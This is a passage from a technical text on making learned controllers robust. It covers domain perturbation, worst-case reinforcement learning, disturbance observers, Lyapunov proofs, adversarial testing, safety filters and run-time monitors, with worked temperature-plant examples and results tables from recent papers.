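It may also help to perturb a quantity that many disturbances and changes in dynamics affect. For example, extra weight, a weak motor and a push all change the torque needed at a robot's joints. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) trained policies with perturbed joint torques and tested them on a real humanoid with modified feet and extra batteries, walking on a soft gym mat. These policies tracked the commanded speed stably in every training run, while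 policies trained with domain randomisation collapsed in every one.

### Planning for the worst in a set of dynamics

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning starts with a set of possible dynamics and optimises the return under the worst of them. For each state s and action a, the designer specifies a set U(s, a) of probability distributions over the next state. The result is a robust Markov decision process, whose values obey the robust Bellman equation:

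V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′)V(s′)]

In a simple example, a machine is either running or stopped, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Once stopped, it earns nothing and cannot restart. While running, it can work fast, earning 1 per step with an estimated 2% chance of stopping; work slowly, earning 0.8 with a 0.5% chance; or idle, earning 0.5 with no risk of stopping.

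The designer suspects that the true chances of stopping may be up to c times these estimates. Stopping is always the worse outcome, so the minimum in the equation always uses the highest permitted chance. The value of always working fast is then

V = 1 + 0.9(1 − 0.02c)V, which gives V = 1/(0.1 + 0.018c)

The same calculation for the other actions gives:

| Size of the set, c | Fast | Slow | Idle | Best choice |
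|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.47 | 7.66 | 5.00 | Fast |
| 3 | 6.49 | 7.05 | 5.00 | Slow |
| 20 | 2.17 | 4.21 | 5.00 | Idle |

A larger set makes the policy more cautious. If the original estimates were correct, working slowly loses 10% of the return, and idling loses 41%. But if the chances of stopping are twenty times higher, working fast earns less than half as much as idling.

The equation can also be too pessimistic because it finds the worst case separately for every state and action, a property called rectangularity. A robot's payload weighs the same wherever the robot goes, but a rectangular set allows a different weight in every state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in a grid world where the agent has to pass dangerous cells to reach a goal. With a large set, the robust solution avoids the path to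 the goal.

When there are finitely many states and actions, a designer can solve the equation by value iteration. For a neural policy, a search over all possible dynamics at every step is usually too expensive, so some methods restrict what the adversary can change. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, restrict it to errors δ in the policy's actions, each of size at most ε:

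Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q(s′, π(s′) + δ)]

They train a critic to satisfy this equation instead of training a separate adversary network, and they find the most harmful δ with a few gradient steps on the critic. They also use an ordinary critic, because a policy trained only for the worst case might do badly in normal operation. When the two critics' updates to the policy conflict, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each.

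Nie and colleagues prove that the exact version of this method converges to the best policy against the worst action errors. The neural version only approximates it. These are the average returns for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with the learning algorithm TD3:

| Training | No errors | Random action errors | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,548 | 5,447 | 719 |
| Random action errors | 5,330 | 4,766 | 2,130 |
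| Separate adversary | 705 | 439 | 56 |
| Worst-case critic | 6,228 | 5,793 | 2,853 |

The separate adversary almost prevented the robot from learning to walk. It did less harm on Hopper, a one-legged robot, where the return without errors was 2,865, compared with 3,155 for ordinary training.

The advantage of the worst-case critic over other methods also varied. With the PPO algorithm, its return under the strongest attack on Hopper was 2,575, compared with 1,852 for the next best method, a difference well beyond the standard errors. On Walker2d, the returns were 1,936 and 1,415, but that difference is no larger than its standard error. All the attacks changed actions, so the results do not show how the policies would cope with a heavier body or a slippery floor.

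Schott and colleagues propose varying the strength of the adversary with the situation. A robot on open ground may recover from a large error, but the same error on a narrow bridge could make the task impossible. They therefore require that, in every state and for every action, the best possible response to the attack achieves

Q(attacked) ≥ Q(worst) + α(Q(clean) − Q(worst))

where α lies between 0 and 1. If the best return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, α = 0.6 means the attack must leave a return of at least 68 within reach. In practice, a critic estimates how much each attack strength would lower the return, and the adversary mostly uses strengths that meet the condition.

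In experiments on the simulated robot Half Cheetah, with three training runs per setting, policies trained against attacks of one fixed strength were robust mainly to that strength. Training against attacks of random strengths gave broader protection, and the adaptive method with α = 0.6 did better still, both with and without an attack. However, these attacks altered only the robot's observations. The only evidence on changed dynamics comes from the grid world, where the adaptive version reached the goal that the fully robust solution avoided.

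### Estimating the disturbance during operation

A policy that can estimate the current disturbance does not have to compromise between all the possible ones. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, apply this idea to a four-legged robot. They treat extra weight, weak motors and pushes as one unknown torque d at each joint. A disturbance observer compares the measured motion with a simple model of the robot, and its estimate d̂ follows

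rate of change of d̂ = L(d − d̂)

where L is a gain that the designer chooses. If d changes by at most R per second, the error in the estimate eventually falls to R/L or less. The controller subtracts d̂ from the motor torques and also gives it to the policy as an input.

With L = 1, which Han and colleagues used, the estimate still misses about 37% of a sudden change after one second and 5% after three. A larger L would make the estimate respond faster but pass more sensor noise to the motors. When the researchers computed the disturbance directly from reconstructed accelerations, without the observer, the real robot quickly lost its balance and fell.

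They trained all the policies on flat ground with at most 3 kg of added weight. On the real robot, which weighs 11.6 kg, they compared PACE with a baseline that had only a learned summary of recent conditions, and with a version of PACE whose policy did not receive the estimate:

| Test on the real robot | Baseline | Torque correction only | Full PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest load carried | 7.5 kg | 11 kg | 11.5 kg |
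| Successful 10 cm step-downs | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Successful 16 cm step-downs | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Successful crossings of large rocks | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The torque correction produced most of the gain in carrying capacity, but the highest step-downs also required giving the policy the estimate. The strongest competing method, HIMLOCO, was compared with PACE only in simulation, where PACE's average speed error was 18% lower across eleven conditions.

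In one simulated test, a sideways push of 80 newtons lasted 0.48 seconds, and the robot recovered 72 milliseconds after it ended, compared with 204 milliseconds for the baseline. Because the observer's estimate could have included only about 38% of the push by the time it ended, Han and colleagues attribute the recovery to the policy and the observer together.

Designers can also put an adaptive controller around a trained policy, as RL2AC (2024) does. Han and colleagues object that the policy then operates in a different control loop from the one it was trained in, so they include the observer during training. Their argument is plausible, but their experiments did not include RL2AC.

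Saj and colleagues used a recurrent network to estimate the forces and torques on their drone from its recent motion and motor commands. They trained the network on about 60,000 simulated flights and corrected its offset with three short real flights. With loads of up to 25% of the drone's weight at its centre, the position error stayed between 2.4 and 3.0 cm, while the plain policy's error rose from 7.4 to 16.0 cm.

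Part of that difference may arise simply because the adaptive system also adds up the height error over time and uses the total to correct the estimated vertical force. Ordinary controllers have long used this technique against constant loads. The plain policy had no such correction and sagged under the weight.

The adaptive policy did worse in fast flight. When the drone carried a swinging load around a figure of eight, its error rose from 5.5 cm at 15 seconds per lap to 14.1 cm at 3 seconds per lap, and it began to lag behind the planned path.

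Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas (2026), in *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control*, estimate both the disturbance's current value and how it depends on the drone's motion. They model the disturbance as a weighted sum of 25 random wave-shaped functions. During training, they draw the weights at random and give them to the policy. During flight, the controller compares each predicted movement with the measured one and adjusts the weights and the scale of the functions.

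They compared this method with controllers that use L1 adaptive control, an established technique that estimates a disturbance from the error of a motion predictor. On a real Crazyflie, the position errors in centimetres were:

| Disturbance | Zhou and colleagues' policy | The same policy without updates | Policy with L1 estimates | Predictive controller with L1 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying in and out of ground effect | 6.4 | 14.4 | 7.1 | 9.7 |
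| Changing wind | 8.8 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Hanging load, 20% of the drone's weight | 6.7 | 15.2 | 7.4 | 9.7 |

The updates clearly matter, but on the real drone the advantage over the L1-based policy is only about 10%, compared with 60% to 70% in simulation. The researchers had to slow the updates on the real drone because the measurements were noisy.

Adaptation can also introduce a failure called bursting. If the drone flies very steadily, its measurements contain little information about the disturbance model, just as records under a fixed gain may not determine A and B. The estimates can then drift until they suddenly cause large oscillations. Zhou and colleagues did not observe bursting in their experiments, but they warn that it could happen and give no guarantee of stability.

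### Proving stability with a learned Lyapunov function

None of these training methods comes with a proof that the closed loop is stable. The error bound for PACE covers the disturbance estimate, but not the robot's motion under its neural policy.

A learned Lyapunov function, like the one Hu, Liu and Wang train alongside their controller, can prove stability for some systems. Some methods use a solver to find violations of the Lyapunov conditions, add each violation to the training data, and retrain until the solver finds none. According to *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), Chang and colleagues popularised this way of learning the function and the controller together.

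The proof applies to a particular region. Suppose the temperature controller uses the LQR gain but cannot apply an input larger than 1 in magnitude. The function V(x) = x² decreases only while the deviation is below 5, because beyond that point even full cooling is too weak. With disturbances of up to 0.1, V decreases only while the deviation is between about 0.17 and 4.5. If A is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the upper limit without disturbances falls to about 3.3. A proof for the nominal plant therefore does not cover disturbances or changed dynamics unless the designer includes them in the conditions.

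So far, researchers have verified such functions mainly for small systems. Hu, Liu and Wang used their method on a simulated three-state system that holds an iron ball at a set height. The solver confirmed the conditions, and a numerical check suggested that the controller works over a larger region than the proof guarantees. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses network structures that make the function positive by design, so the solver has fewer conditions to check. It enlarges the verified region for a path-tracking controller without retraining, and leaves systems with more states to future work.

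*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark based on a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. A neural network also stands in for the quadrotor's dynamics, which makes verification easier but means that the proof applies to that network. To extend the proof to the real quadrotor, the designer needs a bound on the network's prediction error. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* describes earlier work that does this using bounds on how quickly the functions involved can change between nearby states.

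*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) puts the limit for exactly verifying neural Lyapunov functions at six to twelve states. A four-legged robot with twelve joints has about 36 states, counting the position, orientation and velocity of its body. The policy in PACE also uses the observer's estimates and the last 40 observations, and a stability proof would have to treat these as additional states.

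## Testing a controller and watching it in operation

Most neural policies have no proof of stability, so their designers have to rely on tests before deployment and safeguards during operation. A test is useful evidence only if it covers the finished controller, including any defences, and measures the failure that matters. For the temperature controller, this could mean running it with values of A from 1.1 to 1.3 and counting the runs in which the temperature leaves its permitted range.

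### Attackers trained against the finished controller

Random errors usually do much less harm than deliberately chosen ones. Suppose an attacker can falsify each temperature reading by up to 0.1. The long-run root-mean-square deviations are:

| Gain | Random reading errors | Most harmful reading errors |
|---|---|---|
| −0.79 (LQR) | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| −2.1 | 0.28 | 2.1 |

For the gain of −2.1, the most harmful errors change sign at every step, which a random test would almost never produce for long.

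A tester can calculate the worst errors for a linear loop but has to search for them when the controller is a neural policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) shows that a most harmful attacker exists for any fixed policy, and uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker that falsifies the policy's observations. Training may not find the best attack, so the damage measured is only a lower bound on the possible damage, as *Adversarial Policies* (2019) points out.

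The tester has to train a new attacker after adding a defence. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for programs that play Go far better than any human. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

Testing against one new attacker may not be enough either, because an attacker's strength depends on its training settings. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 2,328 attackers against each policy, where earlier work typically used 30 to 200. The most damaging settings for one defence were mostly different from those for another. The table compares their method, Advis, with two others. SA-Reg penalises a policy for changing its actions when the observations change slightly, and WocaR-RL trains an extra network to estimate the worst-case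 return.

| Robot | Method | Return without attack | Return under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 |
| Half Cheetah | SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 |
| Half Cheetah | Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 |
| Walker2d | WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 |
| Walker2d | SA-Reg | 6,129 | 401 |
| Walker2d | Advis | 4,627 | 2,155 |

WocaR-RL had the highest return without an attack and the lowest under attack. However, Andam and colleagues tested it without the SA-Reg penalty that earlier work had used with it. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) put the penalty back and also used 2,328 attackers. WocaR-RL's worst return on Half Cheetah rose from −89 to 4,397, higher than the figure for Advis.

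An average over attackers can hide such failures. Andam and colleagues ranked five policies by mean return over 432 attackers, and the top-ranked policy failed catastrophically against some attackers. They recommend reporting the minimum return, or the average over the worst few per cent of attackers.

Testing one method on one robot in this way takes about 1,382 processor-hours, or just under a day on a machine with 64 cores. Testing a smaller random sample of settings takes less computing time but is less thorough. Against one defence, no sample of up to 56 settings found a stronger attack than the full set did, although larger samples came closer.

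Weak attacks can make a poor policy look robust. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) used three standard attacks that follow the gradient of the policy's loss at the current step and do not plan ahead. One lunar-landing policy scored 28% to 47% higher under attack than without it. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to the policy being so weak that small errors sometimes helped it. A driving policy kept exactly 100% of its score under every attack and every defence, perhaps only because it hardly used its observations.

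### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a controller fails in a share p of runs. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

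One failure in 30 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 9.5% to about 15%. To show a failure rate below one in a thousand, a designer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, which is feasible in simulation but rarely on hardware.

Comparing two controllers takes fewer runs. The four-legged robot of Han and colleagues completed five of five high step-downs with their method and none of five without it. If the two controllers were equally good, the probability of a result this favourable to the new one would be only 0.4%. The trials are good evidence that the method helps, but five successes don't rule out that the new controller fails almost half the time.

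The bound applies only to conditions drawn the same way as the test conditions. Thousands of laps without a red square can't show whether a policy has a backdoor that the square activates. If a policy fails in one of every 10,000 situations, random testing will probably miss the failure, but an attacker who knows the situation can create it and make the policy fail every time.

The runs must also be new, because a controller selected for passing a test may have passed by chance. Suppose a designer tests 20 controllers that each fail on 10% of runs, and keeps any that passes all 30 test runs. Each has a 4% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 58%. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem when they choose a controller's safety margin. They fix the candidate margins and their order in advance,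 test each on fresh episodes, and keep the last one that passes. This bounds the probability of an unsafe episode without assuming anything about the plant model.

### Sweeps, searches and hardware

A sweep changes one condition at a time and records where the controller fails. It should extend beyond the expected range to show how much margin remains before the first failure. With the LQR gain, the temperature plant becomes unstable once A exceeds about 1.79. Each run also has to last long enough to reveal the instability. At A = 1.85, a deviation takes about a dozen steps to double, so a run of three or four steps might look normal.

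Sweeps over frequency have a similar weakness, because a resonance can be narrow. The table shows how strongly the two gains amplify a disturbance that repeats after a given number of steps:

| Disturbance | Gain −0.79 | Gain −2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.7 | 0.53 |
| Repeats every 10 steps | 1.4 | 0.55 |
| Repeats every 4 steps | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Repeats every 3 steps | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| Repeats every 2 steps | 0.71 | 10 |

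A sweep that stopped at three steps would make the gain of −2.1 look safer overall.

When there are too many conditions to test them all, an optimiser can search a simulator for failures. Finding none proves little unless the search could have reached the relevant failures. The driving search that Burbano and colleagues tried missed almost all the crashes that a slow oscillation could cause. *UACER* (2025) tests a policy first by varying mass and friction without an attacker, then by freezing the policy and training an attacker against it.

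Hardware trials can reveal errors that the simulator shares with the policy. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a learned safety measure for a ground robot briefly turned negative during a real run, which meant the robot had left the set it was supposed to stay in. The physical margin that the designers had added around the obstacles prevented a collision.

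### What benchmarks have found

Most papers test their own method under their own disturbances, so their results are hard to compare. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than sixty simulated tasks in which a tester can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment. In its experiments, the performance of the standard algorithms PPO and SAC fell quickly as noise increased, especially when they were trained without noise.

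*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds delays and changes in a scene's appearance or layout. The library contains 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones, and its tests cover 273 disturbance settings. The main comparison uses 20 of the algorithms on walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks, with five training runs per algorithm and 20 episodes per condition.

The robust algorithms did better on average, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances to 5.1 under the strongest, on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task. The disturbance that a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. For example, a method trained against false observations also led when the actions were disturbed. Online robust methods usually improved more on their base algorithms than offline ones did.

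Combined disturbances did more harm than any single one. The strongest online and offline methods both fell below half their normal scores. Of the single disturbances, changes in dynamics caused the largest losses. On the walking task, delay alone reduced the score by about two thirds, because a late action can make a balancing robot fall.

A high score did not always mean safe behaviour. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, two methods reached about 99.6% performance, but one kept within its limit on joint violations in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

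The physical size of a disturbance can also be a poor guide to how much it harms performance. Chen and colleagues tested a vision-language-action model that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. Strong blur changed the image by only 13% but reduced performance to a third of normal, while a brightness change that altered the image seven times as much had almost no effect. The benchmark applies the same grid of disturbances to every policy, so a good score does not replace testing a policy with attackers trained against it.

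### Correcting unsafe actions

A safety filter checks each action before the plant receives it. If the action is safe, the filter leaves it alone, and otherwise it substitutes the closest safe one. The designer describes the safe set by a function h that is at least zero inside the set and negative outside. For a control barrier function, every action must satisfy

h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − η)h(x(k))

where η is greater than 0 and at most 1. If h is the distance to a limit, each step may use up at most a share η of the remaining distance. A plant that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

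Suppose the temperature deviation must remain between −2 and 2. The two limits give h = 2 − x and h = 2 + x. With η = 0.5 and the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), the condition becomes

−1 − 0.7x ≤ u ≤ 1 − 0.7x

At a deviation of 1.5, the input must lie between −2.05 and −0.05. If a neural policy outputs heating of 0.5, the filter applies −0.05 instead, and the deviation rises to 1.75, covering half the remaining distance to the limit. The LQR gain gives −1.19, which the filter leaves unchanged, as it does every LQR input in the safe set.

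To allow for disturbances or model errors, the designer subtracts a margin c from the predicted value of h, as in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026). For disturbances of up to 0.1, a margin of 0.1 changes the condition to

−0.9 − 0.7x ≤ u ≤ 0.9 − 0.7x

The guarantee does not hold if the disturbance exceeds the bound. If the disturbance stays at 0.2 while the policy keeps pushing upwards, the deviation settles at 2.2, outside the safe set.

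A predictive safety filter accepts an action only if the plant could still follow a safe plan afterwards, usually one that ends where a trusted controller can take over. Suppose a car that can brake at 5 m/s² is approaching a wall at 10 m/s from 20 metres away. If it coasts for one second, it will have 10 metres left and need exactly 10 metres to stop, so the filter allows this. If it speeds up steadily to 12 m/s over that second, it will have 9 metres left and need 14.4, so the filter rejects the action. But if the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it will need 12.5 metres to stop after coasting and will hit the wall.

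*Physical AI* (2026) lists the conditions for a barrier guarantee. The plant must start in the safe set, the model must be valid, the actuators must be strong enough, and the timing must be right. In the temperature example, a one-step delay can break the guarantee. If the filter still uses the old reading of 1.5 when the deviation has risen to 1.75, it again allows an input of −0.05, and the next deviation is 2.05.

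### When the filter's model is wrong

Poisoned records can make a filter harmful even when the controller is good. Suppose the attack of Digge and colleagues makes A look like −0.8 instead of 1.2. With the same limits and η = 0.5, a filter built from the false records requires

−1 + 1.3x ≤ u ≤ 1 + 1.3x

At a deviation of 1, the LQR gain gives an input of −0.79, which would reduce the deviation to 0.41. The filter classifies this input as unsafe and replaces it with +0.3, so the deviation rises to 1.5. At the next step it replaces −1.19 with +0.95, and the deviation reaches 2.75. Both corrections satisfy the barrier condition on the apparent plant, and checking the filter against the false records would not reveal the error. The designer therefore needs trusted data for the filter as well as the controller. Shinohara and colleagues have shown that unprotected records are not enough when an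 output has a hard limit.

A model can also be wrong because the data lack variety. Kushwaha and Biron fitted models to simulated drones whose inputs came almost entirely from an existing policy, with very little added variation. They set the filter's margin to cover 95% of the model's errors on similar data. When they trained new policies, the margin covered as little as 3% of the errors on the drone tasks. One model wrongly predicted that more thrust from a motor would reduce the drone's upward speed.

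Larger random variations in the recorded inputs restored coverage to between 88% and 96%. Recalculating the margins for the new policies without improving the model also restored coverage, but it made the margins 5 to 13 times larger. This left the actuators too little room to meet the height limits.

With the improved data, no drone or cart-pole episode violated a constraint that the filter covered. On walking and running robots, the filter still allowed velocity violations in up to 2.4% of steps. Kushwaha and Biron also added filters to 120 policies trained by other methods. Their test on fresh episodes certified 114 of these policies with the filter and 78 without it.

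In other experiments, failures also became less frequent but did not disappear. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) reports that, with 20 obstacles, a filter reduced the share of runs with collisions from 19.4% to 10.8%. When several obstacles are nearby, the filter's safety conditions can conflict, and the actuators may be too weak to satisfy them all.

*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) lowered the friction under a simulated vehicle without updating the vehicle's models. At 70% of the original friction, the vehicle was unsafe in 7 of 16 obstacle layouts without the safety filter and in 1 of 16 with it. At 85%, it was unsafe in 3 layouts without the filter and in none with it. Even zero failures in 16 independent layouts would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

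*V-OCBF* (2025) found that learned filters lost little safety when random noise of up to 20% of the possible control action disturbed their corrections. This suggests filters can tolerate moderate random errors. A poisoned model is a harder test because its errors are consistently in one direction.

A filter can update its model during operation. The filter in *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a large set of candidate models and compares each one's recent predictions with what happened. It then requires an action to be safe under every model whose error is close to the smallest. Suppose the candidates for the temperature plant have A = 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. From a deviation of 1 with an input of −0.5, they predict 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1. If the next deviation is 1.05, the filter would rely mainly on the third model.

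In a simulated drone with an unknown load and sudden changes of wind, this filter kept every run safe and reached the goal, while other adaptive and robust filters succeeded in 0% to 88% of runs. AL-Sunni and colleagues also demonstrated it on a real drone and a small racing car. The guarantee requires that at least one candidate is no more optimistic than the real plant and that the filter keeps that candidate in use. A short comparison reacts quickly but is sensitive to noise, while a long one continues to use data from before the change.

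### When the sensors are wrong

Even a filter with a perfect model needs an accurate estimate of the plant's state. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) flew a real drone that had to stay within a square from −3 to 3 along each axis. The attack altered one of eight position and velocity measurements. With an ordinary filter, the drone left the square when the attack fixed a position reading at 2.5, multiplied it by 0.25, or added 1.5 to it. Random noise did not make it leave.

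The secured filter computes where the drone would be for every combination of sensors that could be giving true readings. It then requires an action that is safe at all of these positions. On the temperature plant, if two thermometers read 1.5 and 0.3 and either could be false, an input of −0.5 is safe in both cases. If they read 1.5 and −1.5, the first reading requires cooling of at least 0.05 and the second requires heating of at least 0.05, so no input is safe for both.

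With the secured filter, the drone returned to the safe square under all the attacks. The experiment was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the two sets of measurements were copies of one estimate and the attack altered one copy. The filter needs a correct plant model and limits on sensor noise and on how many measurements the attacker can alter.

Separating the filter from the controller helps only if they do not share faults. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a filter that uses the planner's corrupted camera stream or map can fail at the same time as the planner.

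### Switching to a trusted controller

A supervisor can also hand control to a simpler controller that the designer understands better, instead of correcting individual actions. For the temperature plant, this could be the LQR gain. The supervisor has to switch while the simpler controller can still recover. If the input cannot exceed 1 in magnitude and disturbances can reach 0.1, recovery is certain only for deviations below 4.5, so the supervisor must reject any action that could take the plant beyond that limit. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes this approach under the name model predictive shielding.

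The trusted controller must also suit the situation. When Tan and colleagues' filter finds no safe action, it commands zero velocity. This is reasonable for a drone that can hover, but a walking robot may fall if it stops mid-step.

Switching to a safe policy more often does not always make a system safer. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) tested several learned supervisors, each with its own learned safe policy. Safety violations occurred in 46% of runs without a supervisor, 2% with one supervisor and 22% with another. The second supervisor was too cautious and switched too often to its safe policy, which was imperfect. Designers therefore have to test the specific supervisor they will use.

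A policy can also come to depend on its safeguard. *CBF-RL* (2025) trained one policy to reach a goal while a filter corrected its unsafe actions. The policy performed well with the filter but much worse without it. A designer should therefore test what happens if the filter stops working.

### Comparing predictions with observations

A run-time monitor can detect that the plant no longer matches its model. It raises an alarm if the residual, the difference between the predicted and measured state, is too large. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses the residual to make a safety filter more conservative as the world model's errors grow.

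The threshold determines how quickly the monitor reacts and how often it is wrong. Suppose the temperature controller takes ten readings per second, and ordinary prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. If wear raises A from 1.2 to 1.85, the prediction is off by 0.65 times the temperature deviation.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms in normal operation | Deviation at which wear triggers an alarm |
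|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | About 97 per hour | About 0.23 |
| 0.25 | About one every two days | About 0.38 |

A monitor can avoid false alarms by waiting for several large errors in a row, but the delay can be dangerous. With the harmful gain of +0.46 from the poisoned records and the input again limited to 1, a deviation of 1 grows to 1.7, 2.8, 4.3 and 6.2 over four steps. If there are no further disturbances, full cooling can still bring the temperature back when the alarm comes after three steps, but not after four.

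Some faults cause no unusual prediction errors. With an accurate model, the gain of −2.1 behaves exactly as predicted, even while it amplifies an alternating disturbance tenfold. The monitor also needs a clean model, and even with one, the residual test of Hu and colleagues did little better than chance against changes designed to avoid detection.

False alarms can do more harm than the attack. Mohan and colleagues tested a detector that replaces a suspicious observation with the last one it considered clean. Without any defence, a driving policy trained with SAC kept its full score under all three attacks. With the detector, its score fell to between 15% and 17% of normal, probably because the car was often acting on outdated observations.

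Averaging the last three observations raised a lunar-landing policy's score from 59% to 75% under the strongest attack. The same averaging cut a driving policy's score to about 54%. A designer should therefore measure how each defence changes the controller's performance when there is no attack, and consider any loss when deciding whether to use that defence.
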